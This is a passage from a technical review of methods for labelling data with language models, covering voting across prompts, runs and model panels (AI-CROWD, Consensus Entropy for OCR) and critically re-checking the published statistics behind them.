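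Voting can still raise accuracy across a whole dataset, because the questions that most wordings get right usually outnumber those that most get wrong. Liu's introduction mentions an accuracy gain of about 9% from voting over ten prompts, though the results on voting cover only agreement. For GPT-4o mini, that gain would mean an accuracy of 0.78 if it is relative, or 0.81 if it is in percentage points. Either figure is well above the average prompt's accuracy but no better than the best prompt's. A builder without reference labels doesn't know which prompt is best, though, and voting at least protects against having picked the worst.

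### Larger models and other voting rules

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested rewording on five larger models in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. The models graded texts, for example by judging whether a chatbot's reply was understandable or scoring an answer's correctness from 1 to 5. Each grading task had its original prompt and four paraphrases. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 when the models ran the same prompt five times at almost zero temperature. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the main results table, though the text gives a summary figure of 0.24. Kimi-K2.5, the newest of the five models, reached 0.47, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o from 2024, so newer models do not seem to fix this by themselves.

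Ten people who graded texts with the same sets of instructions reached a kappa of 0.80. This benchmark is uncertain because Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings was 0.63, and the two measures usually give similar values. Both figures are still far above the models'.

Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the question. One prompt asks "Is the response understandable?" and its paraphrase asks whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". A rambling reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a careful grader could answer yes to the first and no to the second. Subasic and colleagues asked annotators whether pairs of prompts required the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for a few differences.

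They then compared ways of combining the five answers on three datasets with human ratings. The figures are correlations with those ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Rule | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt alone | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score with more than half the votes | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
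| The same, with the average where no score has more than half | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Taking the most common score did worse than the original prompt on two of the three datasets. Requiring more than half the votes looks best, but this rule apparently leaves out every item without such a majority, which was about 41% of items on tasks with more than two possible scores. The remaining items are probably easier. When the items without a majority are given the average score, the rule beats plain averaging on only one dataset. The rule is therefore better for picking out items to send to a person than for labelling everything.

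Subasic and colleagues also found votes over prompts more reliable than votes over models or over both. Five prompts on one model share that model's mistakes, so one would expect them to agree more even if prompts were the worse choice. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that the votes may not be independent. They did not compare the five prompts with five runs of one prompt, so some of the gain may come from asking five times. This is plausible because, in their data, five runs of a fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.7 had a kappa of 0.39, almost the same as five wordings at a temperature near zero.

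### Varying prompts, samples and models together

A builder has to vary one thing at a time to find out where disagreement comes from. Camuffo and colleagues propose a protocol with P prompts of the same meaning, S runs (or samples) of each prompt, and M model families. For a single label from a fixed list, they recommend three to five prompts, 20 runs and two model families, which makes 120 to 200 answers per item. Their minimal version has three prompts, ten runs and one model.

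Variance was measured with the models at a temperature of about 1, because temperature zero hides how close a decision was. GPT-4o, asked 100 times which of two business plans was more likely to succeed, gave plan A a probability that ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. At temperature zero the label would have been A every time.

The vote goes in stages, first over the runs of one prompt on one model, then over that model's prompts, then over models. This can produce a different winner than counting all the answers together. Suppose three models each label a clip using three prompts and five runs per prompt, giving 45 answers. One model answers "fear" every time. The other two answer "fear" on two runs out of five and "neutral" on three, whatever the prompt. "Fear" wins by 27 to 18 if all the answers are counted together, but "neutral" wins the staged vote by two models to one. The staged vote stops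 one very consistent model from outvoting two others, but it also discards how close those two were to a tie. With the recommended two model families, the last stage has no winner whenever the models disagree, so the second family in effect only flags disagreement.

The protocol reports agreement separately for prompts and for models. A builder could also extend the method that worked for DDEP, which splits vote entropy into wording and model parts. In this example the total entropy is 0.97 bits. The average entropy within a set of five runs is 0.65 bits, and differences between models add the remaining 0.32. Differences between prompts add nothing, so rewriting the prompt would not help here.

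Camuffo and colleagues also recommend practices such as shuffling the order of the answer options, letting the model reply "cannot judge", and rerunning a fixed set of items whenever the model changes. If kappa between prompts or models is below 0.4, they would revise the design or bring in people. For labels that feed a statistical analysis, they want experts to label 5 to 10% of the collection, and only this step helps show whether the labels are correct.

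Most of Camuffo and colleagues' evidence on wording and models comes from a single pair of business plans, both for clothing companies. Across 20 answers each, five of six models chose plan A between 75% and 100% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose plan B 85% of the time, which is a large difference. The reported average kappa of 0.026 is much less informative. Two models that each choose A on 80% of independent runs will match on 68% of them, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is about zero even though the models' preferences are identical. Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that kappa is meant for distinct items.

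The closest the paper comes to testing the full protocol is a worked case with 200 transcripts of company earnings calls. Two models each ran four prompts ten times to score how clearly executives explained their strategy. Weighted kappa between the models was 0.52 to 0.68. On 30 transcripts, agreement with human consensus was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the paper calls moderate. The paper does not compare this with a single prompt run once, so it is unclear what the other 79 answers per transcript added.

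### Ten runs of the same prompt

Repeated runs also give a measure of certainty, which is the share of runs that voted for the chosen label. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 on 27 labelling tasks from published social science, with at least five runs per text at a temperature of 0.7. About 85% of the labels were the same on every run, and these were 19.4% more accurate than the rest.

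Most errors were probably still among the consistent labels. GPT-4's average accuracy over the 27 tasks was 0.86. If that figure holds here and the 19.4% difference is in percentage points, the consistent labels were about 89% right and the inconsistent ones about 70%. Each 1,000 labels would then include roughly 94 errors among the 850 consistent ones and 46 among the 150 inconsistent ones. Having a person check every inconsistent label would catch about a third of the errors.

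Certainty was a weaker signal of correctness on harder material. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) asked models to label features such as dancing, fasting or the level of arousal in 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. Four models ran the same prompt ten times. Across 214,529 labels, the correlation between certainty and correctness was 0.12. It was 0.36 for GPT-OSS 120B and 0.23 for DeepSeek V3.1, the two models with the highest F1 scores, and −0.01 for the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B.

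Labels with a certainty above 90% were right 81% of the time, against 68% for labels with a certainty of 50% or less. However, about 84% of the reference labels were "absent", because most rituals lack most features. Always answering "absent" would therefore have been more accurate than the models' most certain labels, though it would not have identified any ritual that had a given feature, such as dancing. Taking the most common of the ten answers improved F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02, and the best F1 was 0.41.

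Repeated runs measure how close a model is to changing its answer, but a model that has misread the codebook will give the same wrong answer almost every time. In a smaller set of features about synchronised singing and movement, Llama 3.2 marked nearly everything as present, including more than 98% of the features that were absent. Ten runs of such a model will look very certain. GPT-OSS did better, presumably because more of its mistakes were cases where it was close to changing its answer. How far to trust certainty therefore has to be checked for each model against human labels.

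### Rewording a question and asking a different one

All of this assumes that the prompts ask the same question, but many builders deliberately write prompts that ask different ones. One prompt might ask about the overall atmosphere of a video clip and another about the speaker's facial expression. If an interviewee smiles through a tense silence, "fear" may be the right answer to the first and "happiness" to the second. Counted as votes for one label, the two answers look like a disagreement in which one must be wrong.

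A builder cannot tell from the size of a change in the answers which of the two has happened. Camuffo and colleagues changed the question about the business plans in both ways and measured how far each change moved the model's preference.

| Change to the prompt | Kind of change | Shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| "A better idea" instead of "more likely to succeed" | different question | 0.3 |
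| "More probable to succeed" | rewording | 3.2 |
| "Better written" instead of "more likely to succeed" | different question | 12.7 |
| Founder's viewpoint instead of investor's | different question | 15.8 |
| "Greater likelihood of success" | rewording | 16.5 |
| Same words with the clauses in another order | rewording | 8.4 to 28.1, against the other wordings |
| Environmental activist's viewpoint instead of investor's | different question | 69.4 |

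The largest difference in their range, 85 points, was between the activist's viewpoint and the founder's. An activist and a founder could reasonably differ, so this is a poor example of unreliable labelling. The shifts from rewording are smaller but more worrying, because nothing in the question explains them.

Voting across reworded prompts can cancel errors caused by a particular wording, and disagreement among the votes is a sign that an item is close to a boundary between labels or that the prompt is too sensitive to wording. Rewording adds no new evidence about the clip, but a prompt about the face can add some if it leads the model to use a detail it would otherwise have ignored. Its mistakes may then differ from those of a prompt about the atmosphere. This helps only if the codebook specifies what the final label describes. If the label is the speaker's emotion, a builder could store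 the answers about face, voice and atmosphere as separate fields, then ask for the emotion given all three. The builder can still ask that final question in five wordings and take a vote.

Rewriting the codebook can help more than voting across paraphrases of it, because paraphrases can't supply rules that the original lacks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three human coders judged whether texts concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.27 with the original instructions. It rose to 0.64 after the researchers added clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Several models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the human coders. Two older, smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions, so a builder should test a new codebook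 on each model in the panel.

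## AI-CROWD: eleven models scored by their agreement with one another

Rewording a prompt doesn't correct a model's own misreadings, so many builders also add models from other developers. They then have to decide which models to trust, usually without reference labels. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) proposes rating each model by how often it agrees with the others. The protocol labels text, not video, but its scores resemble DDEP's. Unlike the DDEP team, de-Marcos and colleagues tested the result on data that already had human labels.

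### From codebook to consensus

The protocol starts with a codebook, which should define each label and explain how to handle borderline cases. Then 10 to 15 models from different developers label every item separately, with no worked examples in the prompt. For the test, de-Marcos and colleagues used eleven small and medium-sized models from late 2025: three from OpenAI, two each from Google, Anthropic and Mistral, and one each from xAI and DeepSeek.

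The researcher then computes Krippendorff's alpha across the models. If alpha is 0.6 or lower, the researcher must improve the prompt or change the panel before continuing. If it is above 0.8, de-Marcos and colleagues consider the panel reliable enough to use its labels in place of reference labels.

Each item then gets its most frequent label, the consensus, even if that label has fewer than six of the eleven votes. Ties go to the label that comes first alphabetically. They occurred on about 1% of items or fewer in every task.

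Two more scores describe the panel. A model's "skill" is the share of items on which it gave the consensus label. Task uncertainty is the average entropy of the votes on each item, with more weight given to votes from models with higher skill. De-Marcos and colleagues write that high skill and low entropy together justify strong confidence in the labels, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that agreement between models does not imply validity.

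### How good the labels were

AI-CROWD was tested on 1,000 items from each of four public datasets. AG News sorts news stories into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. IMDb sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and DBpedia-14 sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 types, such as artist, village or album. SciCite sorts citations in scientific papers by whether they give background, use a method or compare results. The models labelled the SciCite items twice, once with a prompt that defined the three labels and once with one that only named them.

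| Dataset | Labels | Alpha | F1 of the consensus | F1 of the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 0.902 | 0.874 | 0.913 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| IMDb | 2 | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.961 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| DBpedia-14 | 14 | 0.928 | 0.985 | 0.987 (GPT-5.1) |
| SciCite, labels defined | 3 | 0.681 | 0.791 | 0.819 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| SciCite, labels only named | 3 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.767 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

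The consensus never beat the best model, but the best model varied by dataset. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on AG News and SciCite but was among the weakest on IMDb and DBpedia-14. Someone without reference labels could not have known when to use it, whereas the consensus always ranked between second and fourth out of twelve. This is a decent argument for voting, though GPT-5.1 alone did about as well, with the same average F1 as the consensus (0.90 over the four datasets, using the longer SciCite prompt).

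All these scores may be slightly too high. The datasets date from 2011 to 2019 and are freely available, so the models may have seen some of the items and their labels in training.

### Alpha as a gate

The 0.6 threshold was useful on SciCite. Alpha for the short prompt fell below it, which under the protocol means improving the prompt. With definitions added, alpha rose by 0.11 and F1 by 0.034.

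A threshold of 0.6 is lenient, though. De-Marcos and colleagues count votes with the Crowd-Kit software library. According to its documentation (Toloka, *crowdkit.metrics.data._classification.alpha_krippendorff*), an alpha below 0.667 indicates unreliable labels, and one between 0.667 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions. Even with the better prompt, SciCite's alpha barely reaches the tentative range.

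A high alpha is also a poor guide to how many labels are wrong. AG News and IMDb have almost the same alpha, 0.902 and 0.909, both far above 0.8, but the consensus was wrong on 12.6% of the AG News items and 4.8% of the IMDb reviews.

The gap can be much wider on harder questions. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked three newer models why school students had got maths questions wrong, based on transcripts of 100 moments from tutoring sessions. The options included a procedural slip, a gap in understanding and "not applicable", for transcripts that didn't contain enough to decide. Alpha between the models was 0.769, which would easily pass AI-CROWD's gate. Kappa between their majority label and the human reference labels was only 0.568, slightly below the best single model's 0.597.

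The models agreed partly because they made the same mistake. When they mislabelled an item from any other category, they most often diagnosed a gap in understanding. They labelled 9 to 10% of the items "not applicable", compared with 21% in the reference labels. All three models diagnosed a gap in understanding even in a transcript where the recording breaks up while the student is partway through a division, leaving the final answer unknown.

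Cohn and colleagues deliberately included many hard cases, and their two human raters had a kappa of just 0.588 before they discussed their disagreements. Some of the models' errors may therefore be matters of opinion. This probably mattered a lot in *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), where three trained people and five models applied 72 codes to messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. The average overlap between two people's codes was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and between a person's and a model's only 0.30. But an education researcher who compared pairs of answers without knowing who had produced them chose the people's 51.5% of the time and the models' 48.5%, which is consistent with no preference. This was one expert's judgement, but it means that low agreement with people doesn't prove that labels are bad either.

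### Does agreement with the consensus identify good models?

De-Marcos and colleagues publish each model's agreement with the consensus and its accuracy against the human labels in separate tables. For AG News, the two measures hardly match. Here are five of the eleven models, with their ranks in brackets.

| Model | Agreement with the consensus | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.974 (1st) | 0.862 (6th) |
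| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.969 (2nd) | 0.846 (9th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.952 (8th) | 0.904 (2nd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.936 (10th) | 0.913 (1st) |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.897 (11th) | 0.814 (11th) |

Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy is −0.01, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The difference in accuracy between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok is too large to be sampling noise, since their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

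The consensus was wrong on 126 of the 1,000 stories, and on those stories a model can agree with it only by repeating the wrong label. Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with the consensus on about 64 stories and got 39 more stories right than the consensus did, so it must have been right on between 39 and 51 of those 64. The skill score counts each of these corrections as a mistake.

Grok departed from the consensus on only 26 stories and got 12 fewer right than the consensus did, so at most 7 of its departures were corrections. It therefore repeated the consensus label on at least 112 of the 126 stories where that label was wrong, and this agreement put it first in the ranking.

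The prompt probably contributed to the large number of shared errors. The protocol calls for definitions and borderline cases, but the AG News prompt only lists the four label names. A story about a software company's profits could be Business or Sci/Tech. If most models choose Business and the dataset labels such stories Sci/Tech, those models will all be marked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices may simply have been closer to the dataset's. Better definitions might remove many of these errors.

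The skill score did much better on other datasets. By the same calculation, the rank correlation is 0.85 on IMDb, 0.97 on DBpedia-14, and 0.77 and 0.93 on the two versions of SciCite. The result on DBpedia-14 is mostly because four models were clearly worse than the others. Those four had accuracy below 0.90, the other seven had at least 0.97, and the agreement scores show the same split. Agreement with the consensus therefore seems reasonably good at identifying a model that is much worse than the rest, but it is less reliable for choosing among models that are all fairly good.

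### Is the measure circular?

The skill score is circular because each model is scored against a consensus that its own votes helped to form. De-Marcos and colleagues write, however, that the score "avoids circularity (since the consensus is derived from all models)".

If eleven models labelled reviews as positive or negative by tossing a coin, each would match the consensus about 62% of the time, because its own vote decides the result whenever the other ten split evenly. The models would appear to do better than chance despite having no skill. Comparing each model with the consensus of the other ten would bring the figure down to 50%, and builders should do this routinely.

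The correction would be small for a panel this size, because the other ten models rarely split evenly. It also wouldn't solve the problem on AG News. If ten models share a misreading, leaving out the eleventh doesn't change the answer key. Models from the same developer are more likely to share misreadings, and three of AI-CROWD's eleven votes come from OpenAI. Shared errors are also why Kohli's nine models were worth only about two independent votes, and they can mislead statistical methods that estimate each labeller's accuracy from the votes alone.

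The mistake matters most if a builder acts on the scores. De-Marcos and colleagues suggest that the skill score could help prune a panel or weight its votes. On AG News, dropping the two models that agreed least with the others would remove both the worst model and the best one. Weighting the votes by skill would do less damage but would also change very little, since weights of 0.974 and 0.936 are nearly equal.

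### A case where agreement tracked accuracy almost perfectly

Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, used the same kind of score on images. They showed four chatbots (Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini) eyesight charts of the letter E turned in different directions, and asked which way each letter pointed. They ran each chatbot in a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode. Across these eight combinations, the correlation between agreement with the consensus and accuracy was 0.998. Gemini in fast mode, for example, agreed with the consensus on 44.2% of letters and was right on 43.0%.

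The conditions were favourable. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 97%, so even a crude measure would have put the models in roughly the right order, whereas on AG News the range was ten points. The models also tended to make different mistakes. Claude's wrong answers were mostly "down" and Gemini's were mostly "right", so the wrong votes usually didn't produce a wrong consensus.

On the chart where every E pointed up, Claude and Gemini in fast mode got none of the letters right. A panel of just those two would have reached the wrong consensus on the whole chart, and the models would still have received credit for agreeing with it.

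Wasif and colleagues acknowledge that the score works only when the most common answer is right, and they recommend checking whether the models lean towards a particular answer. This is easy with eyesight charts, because the researchers know how many letters point each way, but nobody knows the true proportions in most datasets. The models in the maths tutoring study leaned heavily towards "gap in understanding", but that was also the most common reference label, applied to 45 of the 100 items. Without human labels, a builder could not have told how much of the lean was bias.

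### Entropy and the number of labels

AI-CROWD's uncertainty score, vote entropy, also isn't comparable between tasks. It can reach 1 bit with two labels, 1.58 bits with three and 2 bits with four. With 14 labels, it can reach 3.46 bits if all eleven models give different answers. More labels also let the dissenting models spread their votes more widely, which can raise the entropy even if the majority stays the same size.

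The published averages are 0.205 for IMDb, 0.388 for AG News and 0.442 for DBpedia-14. By these figures DBpedia-14 is the most uncertain of the three, yet it has the highest alpha and F1. Dividing each average by the largest value possible for its task puts DBpedia-14 lowest, as one would expect. De-Marcos and colleagues mention that IMDb has only two labels, but still compare the tasks using the unadjusted averages.

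The SciCite figures, 1.108 and 1.447, are higher than should be possible with three labels. The example in Toloka's *crowdkit.metrics.data._classification.uncertainty* gives an even split between two labels a score of 0.693, so the library uses natural logarithms. On that scale three labels can't score above 1.10.

Measuring entropy in bits doesn't explain the published figures either. With the shorter prompt, the average model agreed with the consensus on 81% of items. If 81% of the votes went to one label on every item and the rest split evenly between the other two, the entropy would be 0.89 bits, and an uneven mix of easy and hard items could only lower the average. The published 1.447 must therefore include something besides the spread of the votes, and the paper doesn't explain what. The two figures still put the prompts in the right order.

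Disagreement between models is more useful within a single task. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 13 models and three political scientists in training labelled the same texts from 14 published studies. On the seven tasks where the people were more consistent, the models' average Gini impurity was 0.075 for texts on which all three people agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they disagreed. Sorting items by model disagreement is therefore a sensible way to find the ones that people would label differently. It would miss most of the AG News errors, where the models made the same mistake.

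### Election posts: more models, no better

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, compared votes by models with votes by people. They collected almost 100,000 posts from X that mentioned the 2024 election, and six models from OpenAI, Google and Meta marked each post yes or no for five categories of harmful content. Crowd workers labelled 1,000 of the posts, three workers per post, and their majority vote served as the reference. The table gives kappa for three of the categories.

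| | Speculation | Conspiracy | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two models (average) | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Between two workers (average) | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Single model against the workers' majority | 0.26 to 0.37 | 0.56 to 0.62 | 0.28 to 0.46 |
| Majority of three models against the workers' majority (average) | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Majorities of three models were usually about as good as the better single models, and combinations of models from different developers tended to do best. On speculation, though, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models in the study, scored highest on its own, with a kappa of 0.37 compared with 0.36 for the best group of three. Majorities of five models did slightly worse than majorities of three.

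The jury theorem predicts the opposite, but only if voters' errors are independent. These models agreed with one another far more than with the workers, so a fourth and fifth model probably repeated the interpretation of the others.

The differences are small, however, and the reference is unreliable. Pairs of workers had an average kappa of 0.21 on speculation, so even an excellent labeller would score poorly against the majority vote of three workers. Speculation was also the category in which workers' political views made the most difference, and only three of the 34 workers were Republicans. These results are therefore weak evidence that Llama 3.1 8B is the best judge of speculation.

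Wang and colleagues emphasise recall, the share of the workers' "yes" posts that the models also caught. For speculation, recall averaged 0.85 across the groups of three, while kappa was 0.31. Recall ignores false alarms, so a model that answered "yes" to every post would have a recall of 1. Given the low kappa, the models probably marked many more posts than the workers did. If the workers had marked 30% of posts as speculation, for instance, the models would have had to mark about 58% to get this recall and kappa.

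For the full collection, Wang and colleagues used the group of three models that had agreed best with the workers in each category. They chose each group from 20 candidates using the same 1,000 posts on which they scored it, so its score is probably a little too high. They report that about 60% of all posts have at least one harmful label and conclude that such content is widespread. Speculation was the most common label, so part of that 60% may come from the models applying it more broadly.

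## Consensus Entropy: agreement between transcriptions of images

All the panels so far chose from a fixed list of labels, so counting votes was simple. Training a language model on scanned textbooks requires a transcription of every page, a task called optical character recognition (OCR). Ordinary voting fails at this task because two models that both read a page well may still write a formula differently or break the lines in different places. If only identical answers counted as agreement, almost no page would have a majority.

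*Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far apart transcriptions are instead of counting votes. Several models transcribe the same image independently, and a transcription is trusted more the closer it is to the others. If the transcriptions are too far apart, a stronger model transcribes the image again. The method needs only the text that the models return, so it also works with closed models. The paper was first posted in April 2025 and presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026.

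### From distances to a vote

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a number from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with nothing in common.

The conference poster for *Consensus Entropy* has a small example, in which three models read the words "CE-OCR" in an image. One of them gets it right, one returns "CE-OER" and one returns "CA--OCR". Each model's mean distance is its average distance from the other two, and its weight is

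wᵢ = (1/dᵢ) / Σ(1/dⱼ),

where dᵢ is the mean distance of transcription i and the sum runs over all the transcriptions.

| Transcription | Distances from the other two | Mean distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE-OCR | 1/6 and 2/7 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| CE-OER | 1/6 and 3/7 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| CA--OCR | 2/7 and 3/7 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The software then lines up the transcriptions and keeps the token with the most weight at each position. If each character is a token, "E" has a weight of 0.74 in second place and "A" has 0.26, while near the end "C" has 0.68 and "E" has 0.32. The result is "CE-OCR". No single transcription has more than half the weight, so an unweighted vote would have given the same answer.

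The score for the whole item is the average of the three mean distances, 0.29. Zhang and colleagues mostly use a threshold of 0.5. The pipeline accepts the panel's answer if the score is below the threshold. If the score is above it, a stronger model receives the image, all the transcriptions and the panel's answer, and writes a new answer.

The experiments with panels seem to have used a simpler rule, selecting one whole transcription, because the results tables describe the panel's answer as a selected output. The official code's documentation, *Consensus Entropy* on PyPI (the main public store of Python software), also describes a function that returns the transcription with the lowest score. If three models each make one mistake in a different place, voting by token corrects all three, while selection leaves one in. But voting by token depends on lining up the texts. ROVER, a method from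 speech recognition that votes word by word, scored 3.2 on maths questions where the best single model scored 40.0. Zhang and colleagues blame answers whose wording doesn't line up, a problem that selection avoids.

### An entropy that runs backwards

The paper defines the score as an entropy of probabilities derived from the similarities, but doesn't explain how to derive the probabilities. Suppose two of three transcriptions are identical and the third differs a little from both, giving the three pairs similarities of 1.0, 0.86 and 0.86. The obvious way to turn these similarities into probabilities is to divide each by their sum, 2.72. This gives 0.368, 0.316 and 0.316, and the entropy, in natural logarithms, is 1.096.

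Three identical transcriptions have similarities of 1, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives a third, so the entropy is 1.099. Perfect agreement therefore gets the worse score, since high entropy is supposed to mean disagreement. Three transcriptions with hardly anything in common, all with similarities of 0.1, would also get 1.099, because dividing by the sum removes the information about how similar the texts are and keeps only how evenly the similarities are spread.

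The code apparently does something more sensible. Its documentation has an example with four readings of a four-character Chinese phrase. Two readings are identical, and the other two each have a different last character. The scores are 0.1667 for each matching reading and 0.25 for each of the others, which are the mean edit distances. A matching reading is at distance 0 from the other matching reading and 0.25 from the remaining two, and (0 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 is 0.1667. An English example in the documentation on PyPI gives scores of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.33, where the same calculation gives 0.09, 0.14 and 0.14, so at least one of the two examples is out of date. Both sets of scores rank the English readings in the same order.

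In practice, Consensus Entropy for transcriptions is an average distance, which ranks agreement correctly. The direction of the scale still needs checking before anyone copies a threshold. Low scores are meant to indicate agreement, but the paper's appendix gives one excellent page a score of 0.9891 and one very poor page 0.0204. These scores are presumably similarities. DDEP's quality score had a similar problem with its sign.

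### Differences of form and differences of content

Edit distance treats all characters alike. Suppose the total on a receipt is 11.90, one model answers "11.90" and another answers "Total: RM 11.90". Both are right, but they differ by 10 edits out of 15 characters, a distance of 0.67. A model that misreads the total as "11.80" is only 0.2 away from "11.90". With a threshold of 0.5, the two correct answers would count as disagreeing, while "11.80" and "11.90" would count as agreeing.

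GPT-4o, for example, answered a question about a receipt with a full sentence where other models gave only the number. After Zhang and colleagues removed the extra words, GPT-4o's accuracy on the items with scores of 0.1 or less rose from 0.844 to 0.930. A builder can avoid much of this mismatch by specifying the output format in the prompt and cleaning the answers before comparing them.

For open-ended questions about images, the paper compares embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Comparing embeddings handles differences in wording well but can easily miss a wrong digit, so edit distance is still better for transcription.

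Small errors in long texts also have little effect on edit distance. Two transcriptions of a 3,000-character page that differ in ten digits have a distance of 0.003, so the page passes at any threshold in the paper. If the page is a set of accounts, those ten digits may be the only part that matters. Comparing transcriptions line by line, or cell by cell in a table, would catch them.

### Against a person's grades

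The most informative test of the score uses 1,000 PDF pages, mostly from Chinese and English textbooks, papers and e-books. The model Qwen2.5-VL-72B transcribed them all, and one person graded every transcription, so it is unknown how far a second person would have agreed. *OCR-Quality* (Zhang, 2025), a separate paper describing these data, reports that 507 transcriptions were excellent, 305 good, 84 fair and 104 poor.

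Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of predicting the grades with one other model. In the first, the model acted as a judge, looking at the page and the transcription and giving a score. In the second, it transcribed the page itself, and the distance between the two transcriptions was the score. The table gives F1 for the best and worst grades and the paper's overall figure for all four.

| Other model | Excellent: judge | Excellent: distance | Poor: judge | Poor: distance | Overall: judge | Overall: distance |
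|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1 | 57.3 | 48.2 | 65.4 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.1 | 70.9 | 54.7 | 67.4 | 36.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 72.3 | 66.1 | 52.8 | 69.6 | 39.8 | 51.0 |

The overall figures are averages over the four grades, except that the distance score for GPT-4o is printed as 48.0 when its four grades average 50.4, which looks like a mistake. Distance has the best overall score with all three models. The paper calls the gain of 15.2 points (42.1%) an average, but it is the largest of the three gains, and the others are 8.0 and 11.2.

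The judge was better at recognising excellent pages in two of the three comparisons, but this means little because calling every page excellent would score 67.3 on that grade. Distance probably does worse there because two good transcriptions can differ in form. Distance was clearly better at recognising poor pages in all three comparisons, and those are usually the pages a dataset builder wants to find. The judges were all models from 2024, though, and a model from late 2026 might judge considerably better.

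### Panels, rerouting and the threshold

OCRBench tests how well models read text in images, with a maximum score of 1,000. On this benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the answers of 210 models were from those of a reference model. For most of these models, accuracy rose as the researchers kept only the items with smaller distances.

Consensus Entropy also tests all 55,154 possible panels of three, four or five models from a set of 24. Panels of three beat their best member 66% of the time, panels of four 82%, and panels of five 91%. The average gains over the best member were 4.2, 12.7 and 17.8 points out of 1,000. Voting did better here than in AI-CROWD, where the consensus never beat the best model. But the panels all draw on the same 24 models and the same questions, so they provide far less evidence than 55,154 separate tests would. On another benchmark, CC-OCR, two of three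 panels did slightly worse than their best member.

Selecting among three runs of one model helped less than the paper suggests. With Qwen2-VL-72B at temperature 0.7, selection scored 875, higher than any of the three runs, but a single run at temperature zero scored 888. Qwen2.5-VL-72B shows the same pattern, with 870 for selection and 879 for the single run at temperature zero. Only the small Qwen2-VL-7B gained, with 852 for selection and 843 for the single run.

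The full system, a panel with rerouting, averaged 907 on OCRBench, against 888 for the best single model in that comparison. Rerouting sent 7.3% of items to the stronger model and raised the panel's score from 902 to 907. The headline gain of 8.2% is for the system's best configuration, which scored 922, over the average single model, which scored 852. The gain over the best single model is 3.8%. Another model in the paper, Step-1o, scored 926 alone, and panels that included it reached 958, so a builder with access to it would have done better to use it for everything or add it to the panel.

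Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold of 0.5 on development data. They describe the method as unsupervised, but finding the best trade-off between accuracy and cost requires knowing the right answers for at least some items. They acknowledge that each application needs its own calibration. For example, on OCRBench-V2, which has 10,000 harder and more varied questions, between 55% and 61% of questions score above 0.5, depending on the model. Someone who had budgeted to reroute 7.3% would have to reroute about eight times as many.

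Ranking items by score is more useful than applying any fixed threshold. On OCRBench-V2, rerouting the 24.9% of GPT-4o's items with the highest scores raised accuracy by 5.1 points, and rerouting 91.2% raised it by 8.8 points. If the score were uninformative, rerouting 24.9% would have raised accuracy by only about 2.4 points. A builder can therefore sort the items by score and reroute as many as the budget allows, to a model or a person.

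The model that redoes an item doesn't need to be much stronger than the others. GPT-4o had the lowest score of three models on the Chinese part of OCRBench-V2, 32.2, yet the system's score rose from 45.7 to 48.0 when GPT-4o redid the doubtful items. Seeing the other models' answers presumably helped. The printed prompt for this step is poorly suited to transcription because it asks for "a natural, conversational tone", which encourages a model to tidy up the text on the page.

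### Do wrong transcriptions scatter?

The method relies on the premise that correct answers converge and errors scatter. Suppose two models are each right with probability p, make their errors independently, and spread those errors evenly over m possible wrong answers. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/m).

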